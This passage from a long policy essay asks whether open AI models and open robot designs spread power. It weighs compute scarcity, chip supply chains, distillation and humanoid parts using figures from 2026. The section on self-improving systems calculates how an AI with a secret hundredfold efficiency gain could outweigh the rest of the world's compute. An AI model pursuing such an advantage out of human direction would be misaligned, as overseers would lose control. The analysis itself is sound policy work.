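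The number of robots in service settles at yearly output multiplied by working life, so a country that makes more robots each year also ends up with more in service. If one country makes 1,000,000 robots a year, another makes 10,000, and each robot lasts five years, the first can keep 5 million in service and the second 50,000. A longer head start hardly helps the small producer. Even if it invented the robot and had built its full fleet of 50,000 before the large country obtained the plans, the large country would match that fleet about 18 days after its factories were running.

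These figures count machines and don't measure strength, since 50,000 robots might be enough to defend a border.

### Baker, Amodei and Sacks

In August 2026 an investor, the head of an AI company and a former White House official argued about much the same thing in public. Gavin Baker, who runs investments at the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic denied this and that its communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Nobody has produced evidence for the remark, and the argument that followed doesn't depend on whether Amodei said it.

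Baker gave his reasons in a long post, which 瓦砾村夫 (2026) reproduces in Chinese in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. He agrees that AI may be dangerous and thinks society can either use regulation to concentrate it in a few chosen companies and politicians or distribute it widely. He prefers wide distribution because he wants as many AIs as possible, to raise the chance that one of them shares his values. He also distrusts anyone who promises to use great power kindly. He quotes a newspaper article, excerpted in English by Reece (2026), in which Mark Zuckerberg argues that relying on a benevolent absolute power has not historically led to safe outcomes.

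Baker's first reason is about variety, which publication does increase. A thousand groups could each adapt an open model to their own values. But chips determine how many copies of each version can run. If one company had nine-tenths of the chips, it could run nine-tenths of the copies, and the thousand groups would share the remaining tenth.

Amodei replied on 15 August that Baker had offered a false choice. He thinks AI "*structurally*" tends to concentrate power, for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation. He attributes this to scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift the concentration towards those with the most compute and chips, roughly the leading AI laboratories and perhaps their hardware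 suppliers. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, his colleague Sholto Douglas had similarly argued that even fully open models don't cure inequality if a few well-funded laboratories hold the compute.

The formula supports part of this claim. A hardware company with vast numbers of chips but no leading model is like the large country with poor designs, and it gains a great deal when someone publishes a good model. A leading laboratory already has both the model and the chips. It would lose some of its advantage by publishing its model, even if it stayed well ahead of everyone with fewer chips. So open weights can weaken today's leading laboratories and still leave power with a few companies.

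Amodei's remedy is regulation that burdens the leaders more than smaller rivals. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy but protect weak people better than a mob does.

David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and previously the Trump administration's adviser on AI, answered two days later. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Kahn, that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". He compared Amodei's idea to a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China imposed no such delay. He also thinks regulation can lead to monopoly. Governments often write rules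 to suit rich industries that lobby for them, he argues, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

Sacks gives good reasons to fear a captured regulator, but they don't answer Amodei's point about chips. If a country abolished every AI regulation, the same few companies would still own the data centres. Sacks comes closer to an answer in an earlier post, quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously on the most advanced models, so no single model seemed likely to dominate. This supports having several owners of capacity, even if none of them publishes anything, but the argument would weaken if there were fewer companies. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, describes a forecast that the two companies will outbid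 everyone else for chips because they earn more from each chip.

All three men have money or a career at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Kahn reports that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion as it prepared to go public. Free models threaten that business. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter essay on the companies' motives, notes that the measures Amodei proposed in July also suited Anthropic commercially. They included tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, and both protect what Anthropic has spent on training. Amodei's statement about concentration is partly against his interest, since he says in it that power concentrates in companies like his own. But it also supports his conclusion that free models from competitors are not enough.

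Baker invests in technology companies and was an early backer of SpaceX. He complained that Amodei's warnings were helping campaigns against data centres, which many technology investors want built. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. The start-ups that venture capitalists fund gain from free models and light regulation. Scott, who writes from outside the industry, objects in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) that neither camp challenges the companies' power.

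Sacks's slogan also leaves out a large middle ground. *taxi driver*, another newsletter essay, observes that the United States treats firearms as too dangerous either to centralise or to distribute freely. One can agree with Sacks that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and with Amodei that publishing the weights won't prevent one.

### Conditions under which the reply fails

The critics' reply holds only if capacity is expensive, fully used, closed to outsiders and hard to design around. If any of these conditions is false, spreading knowledge can do much more than the formula implies.

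**Capacity is cheap.** The reply fails if others can afford to build enough capacity before the leader can exploit its advantage. Muskets met this condition, and so do Teece's running shoes. In another of Teece's examples, Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s but lost out to many much smaller firms that soon copied the foam and made it more cheaply.

**Capacity is idle.** Sometimes production capacity already exists outside the leader's control and lacks only a good design. Imagine a leading firm that makes 40,000 robots a year, and a thousand workshops that could each make 50 but have no design worth building. If someone publishes one, the workshops can make 50,000 robots a year without anyone building a new factory. Jeremy Howard's plan to pool gaming computers for AI training relies on this kind of idle capacity. The capacity must be of the right kind. The workshops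 must be equipped to build robots, and they would not help if they all had to buy their motors from the leading firm.

**Capacity can be rented.** An actor with a design but no factory can rent someone else's. Teece recommends this when there is enough capacity and a choice of suppliers. A sole supplier can demand better terms, or copy the product and become a competitor. In Zuckerberg's planned auction of computing power, for example, Meta would be the only seller. Renting can prevent domination only if there are several sellers, not all under the same ruler, who keep selling even when a customer starts to threaten the leader.

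This condition is most likely to fail because of governments. Teece remarks that a firm can rarely gain exclusive control of a specialised asset without a government's cooperation. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials then began to assess what losing access to the leading American models would cost their economy. British customers had been willing to pay throughout. An open model of similar quality would have solved part of the problem, but only if they could run it on hardware the United States could not switch off. Britain has since pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

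**A better design can replace capacity.** In the formula, a country with a tenth of its rival's factories can equal its output if each factory produces ten times as much. Gains that large do happen in software. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, an opinion piece, argues that more computing power still generally produces better AI but is no longer the only factor. However, a small producer that relies on a better design has to keep it secret. If the design is published, the larger rival can use it too, and its tenfold lead in output returns.

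A new design can also make existing factories obsolete. Teece notes that while several designs are still competing, firms use general-purpose equipment and specialised factories matter little. None of the early makers of steam cars survived after the petrol engine became standard. De Havilland put its Comet jet into production early, with a flawed design, and that commitment left it unable to switch to the better one that Boeing developed. A company that has tooled its factories for one kind of robot could get stuck in the same way if a different kind worked better.

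The most helpful design would avoid the scarce input altogether. Orwell thought the only thing that might reverse the drift towards fewer and stronger powers was a method of fighting that did not depend on "huge concentrations of industrial plant". For robots, the equivalent might be a motor that needs no rare magnets. Its inventor could publish the plans without handing the advantage back to the owners of the magnet factories, as long as the motor did not depend on some other part that only a few firms could make.

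## Running AI at scale: what open models give and what chips withhold

Open-weight AI models offer the clearest current test of the two arguments, because anyone can copy the knowledge for free but still needs chips, which can't be copied, to run it. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model close in ability to the best American ones. A day later, engineers at a cloud company had it running on 32 chips and published a record of what was required.

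### Training a model and running it

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on one token takes about three times as much compute as having the finished model write one. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about as much compute as writing 90 trillion. A heavy user who has the model write 100,000 tokens a day would need about 2.5 million years to use that much compute. Ten million such users would use it in about 90 days, and would use the same amount every 90 days after that.

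These are round, invented figures, and real developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. But they still illustrate how a free download spares everyone else the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. That running cost is small for one user but soon exceeds the cost of training for a service with millions of users. A group that wanted AI to replace a country's police and officials would need to run it at the larger scale.

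### What one copy of Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters in the description it wrote for Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. It stores most of them at 4 bits each, or half a byte, so a first estimate of the size of the weights is:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

To answer quickly, the chips must hold all of this in their own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of it. The weights alone would need 18 of these chips, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on.

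In practice it took 32 chips, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company's record of its test. The downloaded file is 1.56 terabytes, partly because some of the model uses more than 4 bits per parameter. That would fill 20 chips, but Hyperstack's software splits each layer into equal parts, one per chip, and K3's dimensions only allow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 parts. With 16 chips, each part would have been too big to fit.

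The 32 chips cost $64 an hour at a "spot" price, which means Hyperstack could take the machines back whenever it needed them. The system could work on up to 49 requests at once, but it had working memory for only about 140,000 tokens across all of them. At full load, requests therefore had to average fewer than 3,000 tokens each, or a few pages of text. One copy of the model can handle dozens of short jobs at once, or a couple of long ones such as reading long contracts.

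K3's design makes the minimum number of chips especially high for the amount of computing it does. Most of its parameters sit in groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of 896 experts for each token. It therefore does about as much computing per token as a model with 104 billion parameters but needs memory for all 2.8 trillion. Someone who asks one question a day needs as many chips to hold the model as someone who runs it around the clock.

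Moonshot also sells access to K3 over the internet, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page. Someone running their own copy at $64 an hour would have to produce almost 1,200 tokens a second, all day, to match Moonshot's price for written tokens. Few people or small organisations have that much work for a model, so although they have the legal right and the technical means to run K3 themselves, they'd save money by buying from someone with busier machines.

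Newer chips make the machine smaller, but it is still expensive. The *Kimi K3* guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several such machines for a service with real traffic. Hyperstack lists eight B300s, a closely related chip, as another minimum. AVADirect's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT-01-G2*, an American retail listing, offers a server with eight B300s for $551,319. Servermall's *Supermicro SYS-822GS-NB3RT HGX B300 NVL8 8NVMe*, a European listing, offers a similar machine for €738,668 before tax. Akash Network, which sells cloud computing, put the median rent of a B300 at $7.98 an hour in August 2026. Renting eight for a year at that rate would cost about $559,000, roughly the American purchase price, although an owner must also pay for electricity and upkeep.

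### A person, a university and a cloud company

The table uses the American price of a server, and the budgets are only illustrations. The largest budget is about half of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

| Owner | Budget | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $10,000 | One rented copy for about six and a half days |
| A university | $5 million | 9 |
| A large cloud company | $65 billion | About 118,000 |

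If each copy could handle 49 short requests at once, the university could handle 441 and the company 5.8 million. The company would get a discount on such an order, but it would also need buildings and power, and no manufacturer could deliver that many servers at short notice. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the company could run thousands of times as many copies of the same model as the university could.

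The university's nine copies are still useful. Its researchers could search the model for hidden behaviour, adapt it to their own work, or keep a hospital's software running if the supplier cut the hospital off. The more modest case for diffusion relies on these benefits, none of which requires the university to match the company.

A person can own a smaller model outright. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers shrank it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it runs on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. The Latent Space newsletter *Muse Glimmer and Spark* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its index of general ability, one fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an earlier and far larger model. One user ran Glimmer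 at 64 to 124 tokens a second on a single gaming card, much faster than anyone can read.

Hobbyists also run bigger models by keeping most of the parameters in cheap ordinary memory. Latent Space describes a user who ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, another Chinese open model, on two gaming cards and 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory, at about 10 tokens a second. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes something similar for K3 with second-hand server parts. Such a setup might suit an individual who doesn't mind waiting several minutes for a long answer, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to serve a city.

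### Where the chips come from

If Nvidia published the complete design of its best chip, anyone who wanted the chip would still have to get it made, and each stage of manufacture has only a few suppliers.

| Stage | What it provides | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The plan of the circuits | Nvidia leads; AMD, Google and Huawei have alternatives |
| Lithography machines | Equipment that prints the circuits on silicon | ASML alone sells the most advanced kind |
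| Fabrication | The finished silicon | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips; Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC are smaller or less advanced |
| Memory | Fast memory placed beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Processor and memory joined in one unit | Mostly TSMC |
| Power | Electricity for the data centre | Many suppliers, but new plants and grid connections take years |

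On Akimitsu's concentration index, chip packaging scores about as high as a market where one firm has 90% of sales. The use of leading AI models scores far lower, so customers have a much wider choice of models than chipmakers have of packaging firms.

A buyer who dislikes Nvidia's prices can switch to AMD, whose chips vLLM also lists for running K3. However, TSMC makes AMD's advanced chips with ASML's machines, so the buyer still depends on the earlier stages of the supply chain, where there are fewer suppliers. Huawei's Ascend chips depend less on TSMC and ASML, and the vLLM guide links to a version of K3 for them. But China's chipmakers can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and they make far fewer advanced chips than TSMC.

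K3 might help more people produce good chip designs, since Moonshot lists chip design among the model's capabilities. As in Teece's theory, the firms with the scarce factories would then gain, because more designers would be competing for the same production lines.

Memory is also a bottleneck. Akash Network cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising until late 2027. Akash profits when customers rent now, so it has a reason to pass on such forecasts.

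Given time, outsiders can supply their own power more easily than any other stage. A server with eight B300 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the cloud company's 118,000 servers would need about 1.7 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. In the essay Meta published in August, Mark Zuckerberg writes that America and its allies are ahead in chip design but slower at building power plants and data centres. He claims that countries like China add more than a gigawatt of nuclear power every other week. That would be over 26 gigawatts a year, which seems much too high, since China has usually connected a few reactors a year. It does, however, build power plants of all kinds very quickly.

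No country has the whole chip supply chain. The leading designers are American, ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. This gives the rest of the world some protection against a single owner, but the protection is limited because these countries' governments mostly cooperate with the United States in restricting sales to China. If the United States wants to exclude a buyer, all of these suppliers may refuse to sell to it.

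Ownership of finished chips is less concentrated than their manufacture, since several American companies run very large data centres. Ownership may become more concentrated if Anthropic and OpenAI outbid everyone else, as in the forecast Patel describes.

### What open models have achieved

Open models have come much closer to the best closed ones than one would expect from their users' shares of the world's chips. Moonshot's description of its open model K3 on Hugging Face includes results from nine coding tests. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all nine, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven, and higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on three. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4, compared with 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for Sol.

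Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself, including one it created. It acknowledges that on one coding test, Fable 5 handed 35% of the tasks to a fallback, which may have lowered its score. The results are from July 2026, and the closed laboratories have released newer models since. Still, Anthropic, which has no reason to overstate Chinese laboratories' progress, puts the best Chinese models within a few months of the American ones.

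Customers can also change suppliers without changing models. NVIDIA offers K3 through its own trial service, Moonshot sells access directly, and anyone with enough chips can host it. If Moonshot raised its prices or closed down, its customers could move to another host. Anthropic points out, in a warning about misuse, that no one can withdraw weights after their release. But K3 has its own terms instead of a standard open-source licence, and Hyperstack advises reading them before building a business on the model.

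Competition from open models has probably lowered the price of closed ones too. In August, Anthropic made the introductory price of its Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Latent Space reports that many people saw this as a response to increasingly strong open models. The price was lower than Moonshot's for K3, so a customer could benefit from open models without using one.

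Chips have become harder to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a large cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median hourly rent of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in autumn 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the rise probably comes from more powerful chips entering the newest group. These price changes make it cheaper to run a small model on old hardware but more expensive to enter the market at the top.

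### Widder, Whittaker and West on concentration

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness would leave the industry about as concentrated as before, first in the 2023 preprint *Open for Business* and again in *Nature* in 2024. They divide AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and ask which of these a company shares when it calls a system open. Usually it shares the model and keeps most of the rest. Even the most open systems, whose data and code are also public, can't include the chips.

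The paper also argues that a company can gain from what it gives away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free frameworks that developers use to build models. Outsiders who build with a company's framework learn its methods and produce work that fits its systems, which makes them easier to hire and their inventions easier to absorb. The paper doesn't deny that openness has benefits, but it argues that openness doesn't spread power by itself.

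Their account of compute has held up well. Chips are still scarce, and Nvidia gains from K3 whether a customer uses the trial service or buys a server.

They were less clearly right about models. In 2023, the strongest open models came mainly from large companies such as Meta and were well behind the closed ones. K3 came from a Chinese start-up and, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, "rattled Silicon Valley" by approaching the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sharing knowledge has made it harder for a few American companies to monopolize very capable models, but it has done little to change who can run them at scale.

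### Doing more with fewer chips

K3 also poses a problem for critics of diffusion. Moonshot works under American limits on chip sales, and it ran some of its published tests on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with those limits. If access to chips alone determined who could build a good model, Moonshot should have been further behind.

Better design may be part of the explanation. Moonshot claims that K3's design turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently overall as that of its predecessor, Kimi K2. If so, a developer using the new methods could match a rival that had 2.5 times as many chips but still used the older methods. But Moonshot has published the new methods, so the rival can use them too and regain its lead.

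Another possible explanation is distillation. A developer doesn't have to discover how to solve a hard problem if it can collect a stronger model's solutions and train on those. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. Meta trained Muse Glimmer to match the probabilities that its larger model, Muse Spark, gave to each possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information, so it needs a great many answers to train on.

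In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats distillation as a way around the shortage of chips. He says he has never asked for a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against "industrial-scale" distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

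He reasons that models improve with computing power and China can make few advanced chips, so it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, but he thinks it can only bring them close to the leaders. He also thinks that whether a model's weights are released matters less than who is behind it. The most dangerous model, he thinks, might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

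Axios reports that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Zuckerberg takes the opposite view of distillation, writing in Meta's essay that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe, and that America won't lead in open models if it forbids this. His view also suits Meta's business, since Meta is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

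The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation of K3 is right, but the answer affects how far the leading laboratories could widen the gap. If K3's quality comes mostly from distillation, they could close their services to suspected copiers or keep their best models for themselves, leaving followers nothing to learn from. If it comes mostly from better design, cutting off access would achieve much less. Either way, Moonshot and its customers still need chips to run the finished model, and distillation makes a good model cheaper to build but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

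Even if Amodei is right about chips, a country may not need the best model or the most copies to cause great harm. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages may need only a model that is six months behind the American frontier and small enough to run on chips the government already owns.

### If a system can improve itself

All these estimates assume that different actors get roughly similar results from each chip. But Zuckerberg writes that an AI system that can improve itself without human help could in theory find ways to get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips.

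It is easy to work out how small the fraction could be. If the system has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *g* times as much from it as anyone else, it outweighs the rest when:

g × s > 1 − s, or s > 1 ÷ (1 + g)

A laboratory with a secret hundredfold improvement would need just under 1% of the world's compute to match everyone else combined. With a 2.5-fold improvement, the amount Moonshot claims for K3 over K2, it would need about 29%. A secret improvement of the ordinary size therefore helps only someone who already owns a lot of chips. A hundredfold one could put a fairly small laboratory ahead of the whole world, but if it were published, everyone would again be competing on their share of the chips.

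Nobody has demonstrated a sudden gain of that size. A system looking for better methods needs compute to test them, so a laboratory with 1% of the world's chips might search slowly. The easy improvements may also run out. Rivals might find the same methods or copy them, since Zuckerberg himself says AI companies absorb one another's innovations within months. Others could probably keep up if the gain came in small steps over several years, but probably not if most of it came within a few weeks.

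Zuckerberg sees two ways to keep a balance. Several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, though he doubts anyone could count on their systems being benevolent. He prefers that Meta and others build so much compute that they can stay competitive by devoting part of it to self-improvement, while people direct the great majority of the intelligence.

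Giving people most of the chips wouldn't be enough for that. Suppose 10% of the world's compute goes to self-improving systems, which become 100 times as efficient, and people use the other 90% with the old methods. The self-improving systems would then have about eleven times as much effective compute. People would keep their nine-to-one advantage only if the laboratories shared each improvement as soon as they found it. Tech Policy Press objects that the essay's only answer to private control over compute is to assure readers that Meta and similar companies will distribute it widely. The same objection applies to relying on laboratories to share their improvements.

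Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But he proposes no rule requiring a company to publish a method that yields a hundredfold gain. He does propose that laboratories give the government access to new models before training is complete. One government could then see those models, and perhaps use them, while everyone else waited for the company to decide what to release.

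## Building robots at scale: parts, factories and supply chains

Someone who has downloaded an open AI model needs only chips and electricity to run it. A robot also needs a body, whose parts come from many industries, and a shortage of any one part can stop production. Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, are among the hardest to build. Their makers hope they will do almost any physical job, which is why people worry about who will own them.

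### What is inside a humanoid

Each joint of a humanoid robot has an actuator, which combines a motor with gears and electronics. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The consulting firm estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Sensors account for another 10% to 20% and computers for 10% to 15%, while the frame and the battery account for 5% to 10% each. The parts for one robot now cost $30,000 to $150,000, and the industry's long-term target is under $20,000.

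McKinsey sells advice to companies that make these parts, so it has an interest in presenting shortages as opportunities. In *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, Casado and Neuberger (2025) describe some of the same bottlenecks. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and want the United States to build up its own robot industry and loosen its regulations.

| Part | What it does | Why volume is difficult | Who makes it |
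|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Turns electricity into motion | Plentiful, but joints need compact, powerful versions | Many suppliers to the car and electronics industries |
| Speed reducer | Turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement | Must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre | Harmonic Drive and Sumitomo, with 95% of the market until recently; Green Harmonic has over 30% in China |
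| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong push or pull | High precision, long waits and little demand from other industries | A small group that includes SKF |
| Bearings and linear guides | Let parts turn or slide smoothly | Standard ones are plentiful; compact, durable ones need separate testing | Many bearing makers; Bosch Rexroth, Hiwin and THK for guides |
| Force and touch sensors | Measure how hard the robot pushes or grips | Makers must calibrate force sensors with little automation | ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot for force; mostly start-ups for touch |
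| Rare-earth magnet | Makes a small motor strong | Refining and processing take place mostly in one country | China has about 69% of mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining |
| Battery | Supplies power | Cells are plentiful, but robots need their own packs | CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI |
| Computer | Runs the AI and coordinates the joints | Chips are available, but combining them safely is hard | Nvidia most often; also Rockchip, Qualcomm and Tesla |

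The speed reducer is easy to describe and hard to make. An electric motor spins fast with little force, whereas a knee has to move slowly with a lot. In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval piece inside a thin, flexible ring with teeth on the outside. The oval presses these teeth into a rigid outer ring, which has slightly more of them. If the flexible ring has 100 teeth and the rigid one has 102, each full turn of the motor moves the flexible ring by only two teeth:

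reduction = 100 ÷ (102 − 100) = 50

The joint therefore turns fifty times more slowly than the motor, with fifty times the turning force minus losses to friction. But small errors in the teeth matter. If the hip angle is off by a tenth of a degree, a foot 80 centimetres away is off by 1.4 millimetres, before the knee and ankle add their own errors.

None of this is secret, since the American engineer Walton Musser patented the mechanism in the 1950s and the patent expired long ago. Yet Casado and Neuberger put the combined market share of Japan's Sumitomo and the German-Japanese firm Harmonic Drive at 95%. That figure must be out of date, because they also report that Green Harmonic, based near Shanghai, has over 30% of the Chinese market, and China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots. Green Harmonic charges 30% to 50% less for reducers that Casado and Neuberger consider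 comparable.

Half a century of public knowledge did little to break the two firms' hold on the market. A newcomer that learned to make the part accurately and cheaply, and had customers close by, seems to have broken it within a few years. This is encouraging for anyone who fears a permanent monopoly, although access to the patent alone was not enough.

Planetary roller screws may be even scarcer. Robots can use them in limbs that need strong straight-line force, and McKinsey finds few substitutes. Many firms make the simpler ball screw because machine tools use it in large numbers, but hardly any other industry has needed roller screws in bulk.

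Plants for robot parts such as actuators are specialised assets in Teece's sense, and suppliers hesitate to build them. Orders for humanoids are too small to justify dedicated production lines, but without those lines the robots stay too expensive to attract large orders. Most robot makers therefore design their own actuators.

McKinsey finds no shortage of components for a robot's computer, but nobody sells a standard, safety-certified controller that can coordinate 20 to 40 joints, often a thousand or more times a second. Published designs and software could help more here than with any other part, because the main thing missing is a tested design. American chip companies also have less power over robots than over data centres. Casado and Neuberger note that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree, runs on a chip from Rockchip, another Chinese company.

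### Robots delivered and robots promised

Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode (2026). AgiBot shipped about 8,400 of them and Unitree about 5,900. Chinese companies had more than 97% of the market, so companies elsewhere shipped fewer than 600.

The promised numbers are much larger than the delivered ones.

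| Measure | Humanoids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 13,000 to 18,000 | Delivered |
| World, first half of 2026 | 19,100 | Delivered |
| World, all of 2026 | 60,000 | Forecast |
| World, 2030 | 500,000 to 510,000 | Forecast |
| Agility's factory in the United States | Over 10,000 a year | Peak capacity |
| Tesla | 20,000 a week, or about a million a year | Company plan |

Counterpoint Research reports Tesla's plan and expects the company to reach this rate "in the near future". Tesla would then make more humanoids in a week than the whole world made in the first half of 2026. In a year, it would make about twice the 2030 output that the research firm IDC forecasts for all manufacturers in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Either IDC's forecast is much too low or Tesla will miss its target by a wide margin. The capacity of Agility's plant, reported in Sacra's *Tesla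 Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*, is also a maximum, and actual output could be much lower.

Even the number of humanoid robots already delivered is uncertain. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while IDC counted nearly 18,000. IDC's figure covers machines with a "semi-human form" (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*), which may explain part of the difference. An earlier report by TechNode (2026) gives Omdia's count for Unitree as 4,200, but Unitree claims to have shipped more than 5,500 (CGTN, 2026). IDC also found that only about 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 humanoids were full-size (CGTN, 2026).

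Few of these machines replace a worker yet. SemiAnalysis estimates that somewhat more than 250 of Unitree's robots do actual labour, and that the company has grown mainly through sales to hobbyists and researchers. TechNode's report on 2026 classes over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, up from about 50% a year earlier. That suggests rapid change, although the commercial category may include robots that greet visitors in showrooms.

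Industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble in one place, are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, over thirty times the number of humanoids delivered, and about 5 million are now in service, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total, or 59%. The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan about 36,200, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000.

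These figures cover buyers, and the makers are more widely spread. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, and foreign firms supplied about 159,000. The Chinese share of this market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to an earlier statement by the International Federation of Robotics, and then slipped to 55%. Foreign companies with decades of experience can evidently still compete in China. Chinese firms have almost the whole market for humanoids, where hardly anyone has much experience.

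### What open robot designs offer

Someone with a small budget can already learn a lot about robotics and build a working robot. LeRobot, a Hugging Face project, offers free software, trained models and recorded demonstrations. It also supports a desktop arm with a public design and parts that cost little more than $100. The user guides one arm by hand while a second arm copies it and the software records the movements. A model trained on enough recordings can then do simple tasks by itself, such as putting a small object in a box. The arm is far too weak for most factory work, but a student can use it to learn much the same methods that a company uses on an expensive robot.

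Berkeley Humanoid Lite, from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses the shortage of precision gears more directly. The humanoid is under a metre tall, and its parts cost less than $5,000. Builders order most of the parts online and print the gearboxes on a desktop 3D printer. The gearboxes use a cycloidal design, which McKinsey also considers easier to manufacture at scale than harmonic gears. The robot can walk using a controller that its designers trained in simulation.

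Printed plastic gears carry less weight than precision steel ones and usually wear out sooner. But a robot that carries books around a laboratory needs less strength than one that carries bricks, so for lighter jobs a good public design can replace one scarce part, the precision gears. The motors still come from factories and, like most small, powerful motors, contain rare-earth magnets.

### K-Scale Labs

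K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up, tried to turn an open design into a product. Its founder, Benjamin Bolte, had worked at Tesla. In *Launch HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that the cheapest humanoid he could find had cost over $50,000, and that he thought he could build one for about $10,000 from parts already on the market.

The result was the K-Bot, which his colleague Mo (2025) introduced in a conference presentation, *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999*. K-Scale published the robot's mechanical and electrical designs as well as its software. Albertson (2025) reported in *k-bot teardown*, a message to a hobbyists' group, that the robot could stand on grass and step to regain its balance after a push. In *The Open-Source Robot*, a newsletter article on the company's failure, Nico puts pre-orders at over $2 million, or about 220 robots at the advertised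 price.

K-Scale nevertheless closed in late 2025. It had raised $4 million but failed to raise the further $10 million to $15 million it hoped for. The Information reported that the company had explored selling itself to two other robotics firms and intended to refund deposits. In his farewell to investors, Bolte released all the remaining designs and software under open licences.

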